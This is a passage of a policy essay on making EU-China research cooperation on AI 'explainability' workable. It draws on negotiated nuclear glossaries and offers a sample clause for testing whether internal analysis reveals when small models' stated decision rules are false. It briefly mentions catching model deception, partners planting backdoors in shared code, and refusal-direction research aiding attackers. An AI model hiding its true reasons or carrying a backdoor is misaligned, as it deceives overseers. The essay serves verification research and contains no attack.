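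Cooperation also suffers when the partners discover that they understood the agreement differently. For example, a year into the project, the Munich group might ask for the activations of a commercial model that a Chinese company had agreed to contribute. The group believes this was the whole point of the project. The company thought it had promised clearer explanations for its users, and now sees foreigners asking for its trade secrets. Each side can honestly believe that the other has broken the agreement. Colleagues at one university would settle this informally, but when the partners are from rival countries, the company may need a ministry's permission to continue, and the ministry may conclude that the group acted in bad faith.

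### When vagueness helps

People often cooperate well without agreeing on everything. In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorised agreements, in which people agree on a practice or rule while knowing that their reasons differ. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to AI policy and recommend such agreements where a disagreement looks hard to resolve soon and a practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The philosopher Jacques Maritain used to tell a story about people with opposed ideologies who said they agreed on a list of human rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

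Stix and Maas also describe the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists maintained broad agreement on concrete policy goals and built links with Soviet scientists, which helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

The paper is about cooperation between two groups of AI policy specialists, not between countries. One group worries mainly about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and the other about the long-term dangers of much more capable AI. The lawyer and the alignment researcher belong roughly to these two groups, so the paper's idea applies well to them. Both could support a rule that gives independent inspectors access to a model's internals, the lawyer to catch discrimination and the researcher to catch deception, without either having to adopt the other's concerns.

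Stix and Maas acknowledge that the parties may not know where their agreement ends, so it can break down suddenly over a new question. Acting early can also cut short a discussion that would have led everyone to a better policy. Their most relevant warning is that agreeing on a broad principle, such as that developers should ensure "responsible AI development", makes it harder to discuss the underlying differences openly and doesn't produce a usable policy either. They want agreements to stay close to specific, practicable measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. "AI should be explainable" is much closer to a broad principle than to a measure of that kind.

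The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer offer a different defence of vagueness. In 1989 they published a study of a zoology museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. Its director wanted evidence about evolution and the environment, but relied on trappers, amateur collectors, a wealthy patron and university administrators, many of whom had quite different interests. They could work together because of what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, such as specimens, maps and standard forms. Each group could use these objects in its own way, but they stayed recognisably the same for all of them.

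"Explainability" might be described as a boundary object, a concept that different groups can share while interpreting it differently. It has some of the benefits of one, because it brings lawyers and engineers to the same conferences and researchers can cite it in funding applications. A more precise term might have excluded half the participants.

But neither defence fully applies to people who don't know that they disagree. An incompletely theorised agreement requires them to set a disagreement aside, and they can't set aside one they haven't noticed. Boundary objects depend less on this awareness. A trapper didn't need to know the director's theories, but he did have to deliver an animal with a record of where and when he had caught it. The specimen and the record allowed people to work together even where they misunderstood one another. A word alone doesn't make this possible, but a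 shared set of models to test might.

Diplomats sometimes know that they mean different things by a word like "explainability" but don't discuss the difference, because a party would then refuse to sign. That can be a sensible way to finish a declaration, but it causes problems later when an official who wasn't at the negotiations copies the word into a call for research proposals and assumes the negotiators had agreed on its meaning.

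### Parallel work and joint work

The precision the parties need depends on what they plan to do together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, divide cooperation into two kinds. In coordination, parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals, but each works independently. Their example is the statement that ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed in Seoul in 2024. In collaboration, the parties work jointly, as when the American and British AI safety institutes tested a model together.

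A vague word does limited harm in coordination. If the EU funds research on explaining credit decisions while China funds research on measuring AI systems, both may learn something useful without waiting for the other's results. The main danger is that each overestimates what the other is doing. Vagueness does more harm in collaboration, where one team needs the other's output to do its own work. If a team in Shanghai sends rankings of inputs when a team in Munich needs activations, the Munich team can't start its part.

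Mutual recognition of test results, which Zhou Bowen has proposed exploring, needs definitions nearly as exact as those for joint research. It resembles coordination in that each country runs its own tests, but a European authority that accepted a Chinese certificate of "explainability" would be relying on what the Chinese testers meant by the word.

### What negotiated glossaries have achieved

One remedy is to agree on definitions. American and Chinese arms control scientists tried this after meeting for almost 20 years. The preface to the National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008) explains that they found they still interpreted terms differently, despite having bilingual participants, interpreters and long-standing personal relationships.

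The scientists gave most of the roughly 1,000 terms only a translation. Where a term had one meaning in one language and several possible meanings in the other, they wrote a common definition. Where people used a term in different senses even within one language, they recorded the alternatives. "Extended nuclear deterrence" has two numbered definitions, one about preventing nuclear attacks on allies and the other about preventing conventional attacks on oneself or one's allies. The entry for "dissuasion" includes a note that American strategists meant persuading other powers not to start a military competition, while the French word *dissuasion* essentially means deterrence.

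Recording the different meanings of "explainability" would work best, because lawyers, regulators and researchers all have good reasons for their usage and are unlikely to give it up. With three numbered meanings in one entry, a funder could write "explainability, sense 3" and be understood in both languages.

The National Academies credit the 2008 glossary with prompting an official glossary by the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. China coordinated the work, and its Permanent Mission to the United Nations submitted the first edition on behalf of all five in the *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015*.

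The second edition, the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), separates two ideas that Chinese readers could easily confuse. It uses 核安全 for nuclear safety (preventing accidents) and 核安保 for nuclear security (preventing theft and sabotage), whereas the Chinese title of the 2008 glossary used 核安全 for "nuclear security". The glossaries may have recorded this change rather than caused it. Even after careful negotiation, the two language versions differ in places. The English foreword counts "60 new terms", while the Chinese version gives 60 as the total number of entries.

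Agreed definitions have not brought the five powers much closer to disarmament. The working group gave the glossary no legal status, and accepting a definition doesn't commit a country to act on it. For example, the five define "de-target" as not aiming missiles at any state's territory in peacetime, but the definition doesn't commit them to stop aiming them. A former British defence secretary, who first proposed such talks among the five, credited them with the common definitions in a European Leadership Network report (2020), but was disappointed by the lack of progress on disarmament.

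In May 2023, the EU and the United States published the first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, with 65 terms. The American telecommunications agency NTIA has cited its definition of accountability. For the second edition, the council's experts added 13 terms and amended 24. They had left some terms "pending" because no law or official document gave a fixed definition. This avoids conflict with legislators, but it also means that the experts could postpone the terms that most needed a definition.

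The experts asked outsiders to comment on their 65 terms and received 34 contributions. None mentioned 24 of the terms, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus. They may have been right, but readers also have no reason to comment on a term if each assumes it means what they mean by it. Asking readers to explain each term without using it would have shown whether they agreed on its meaning.

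Brookings and Tsinghua didn't settle any definitions jointly, but their separate glossaries showed where the two sides differed, which is the purpose of step 2 of the test. The glossaries have had no clear effect on policy so far. TC260 hardly changed its wording on explainability when it revised its framework the following year.

The nuclear glossaries helped people who already had specific things to discuss, such as warheads, enrichment plants and inspections. The American and Chinese scientists needed two years for theirs, even though they planned to define only about 100 of its 1,000 terms. A research team could agree on the few terms it needs much faster, because its definitions only have to work for one project.

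### A clause that avoids the word

The Shanghai and Munich team could build its project around checking whether a stated reason is the real one, which is the overlap that the ban revealed. The following clause sets out what the teams would study, their access, their methods, their criteria for success and what they would share.

| Element | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Object | The teams will study 400 small language models. Each approves or refuses invented loan applications by a secret rule chosen by an independent body. Each comes with a written statement of the facts that decide its answers. Half of the statements are true. |
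| Access | Both teams will receive every model's weights and may record and change its activations (激活值). Neither will use commercial models or personal data. |
| Method | Each team will form two groups, which will judge whether each statement is true. One group will see only inputs and outputs. The other will also analyse the model's internals. No group may run a model on more than 20 applications, and all groups will have the same time and computing power. |
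| Pass criterion | In both teams, the group with internal access must judge at least 10 percentage points more statements correctly than the group without it. The two groups with internal access must also reach the same verdict on at least 85% of the models. |
| What is shared | The teams will publish the models, the code and every verdict, including the wrong ones, in English and Chinese. They will not share methods for removing a model's safeguards. |

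The numbers are suggestions. If the groups without internal access judge 280 statements correctly (70%), the others need at least 320 (80%). With 400 models, luck alone would rarely produce such a gap. The limit of 20 applications matters because a group with unlimited attempts could work out a simple rule from the outside, which an inspector facing a large commercial model usually can't do.

The 85% requirement guards against the problem Mahale found, in which competent analysts reach different conclusions about the same model. If two groups are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of the models (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Agreement on 85% would suggest that the verdicts depend more on the models than on the analysts' choices.

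Current tools would probably fail the test. In the *Pando* experiments, which inspired this design, the best internal methods gained at most 5 percentage points. The funder should therefore pay for a completed test whether or not the tools pass, because a clear failure would also be useful to know about. A pass would be limited evidence, because small models with planted rules are much simpler than the systems that worry safety researchers.

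The Chinese version of the clause uses 激活值, the technical term for activations, because the metrology guideline's phrase for "internal states" is less precise. The teams should write down what happens if the two language versions conflict.

Each of the three supporters could accept this clause for a different reason. The lawyer would learn whether authorities can rely on internal analysis to catch a bank that gives false reasons. The regulator would get a repeatable test with published reference models. The researcher would find out whether looking inside a model adds anything to questioning it from outside. All three would know that their reasons differed, so this would be an incompletely theorised agreement rather than a merely verbal one.

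### Would rivals take the risk?

Even a well-defined project can be too risky for rivals to pursue together. Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers of joint safety research: it may advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

They use these dangers to compare four areas of research. They judge that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on mechanisms for verifying claims about AI and on shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents, than on shared infrastructure and evaluations. They don't rank the areas within each pair. Protocols mostly record existing knowledge, so they reveal little, although countries may try to shape them to their own advantage. Countries could use shared computing power to train dangerous systems. Evaluators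 may have to share methods for getting the best performance out of a model, and these can also make the model more useful. Asking models to "think step by step" began as such a method and is now part of how some of them work.

Interpretability isn't one of the four areas, so the paper doesn't assess it. The risks of cooperation seem to vary greatly with the project. Joint work on the internals of a leading company's newest model would require sharing the model's weights, the company's most valuable secret. Research on how models refuse dangerous requests can also help attackers, as the work on refusal directions suggests.

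The sample clause carries much less risk. It uses small models that both teams will publish anyway, and it excludes personal data and commercial systems. It also resembles verification as Bucknall and colleagues describe it, which means confirming or refuting a specific claim about a model, such as that it learned from a given dataset. They distinguish this from uncovering unknown facts, such as what data the model learned from. Under the clause, the teams would confirm or refute a given reason. Someone could still use the resulting methods to improve a model, but the same is true of most published research on neural networks. Developing the shared code in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, as Bucknall and colleagues propose for verification tools, would also work against backdoors here.

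Countries more hostile to each other than China and the EU have cooperated on technical problems. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods for verifying limits on nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped arms control negotiations progress. They could do this without trusting each other's intentions because both knew what they were measuring.

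Official talks on AI have been much less specific. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at their 2023 summit, and that the two governments held a dedicated dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. That November the presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side can keep that promise by itself, so this is coordination. The EU and China also discussed AI in September 2023, as part of a wider dialogue on digital policy. None of these talks is known to have produced a plan for joint research on model internals.

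Universities are in a better position to begin. Researchers in the United States and China write more AI papers together than researchers in any other two countries. China has also been the most common foreign partner for American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The Shanghai and Munich team would have to follow its own countries' rules, which typically means checking partners against sanctions lists, looking for military links, and finding out whether export controls cover anything it plans to share. Those checks would be much easier with the sample clause than with a promise to work on "explainable AI", because an export control officer could see from the clause exactly what would cross the border.
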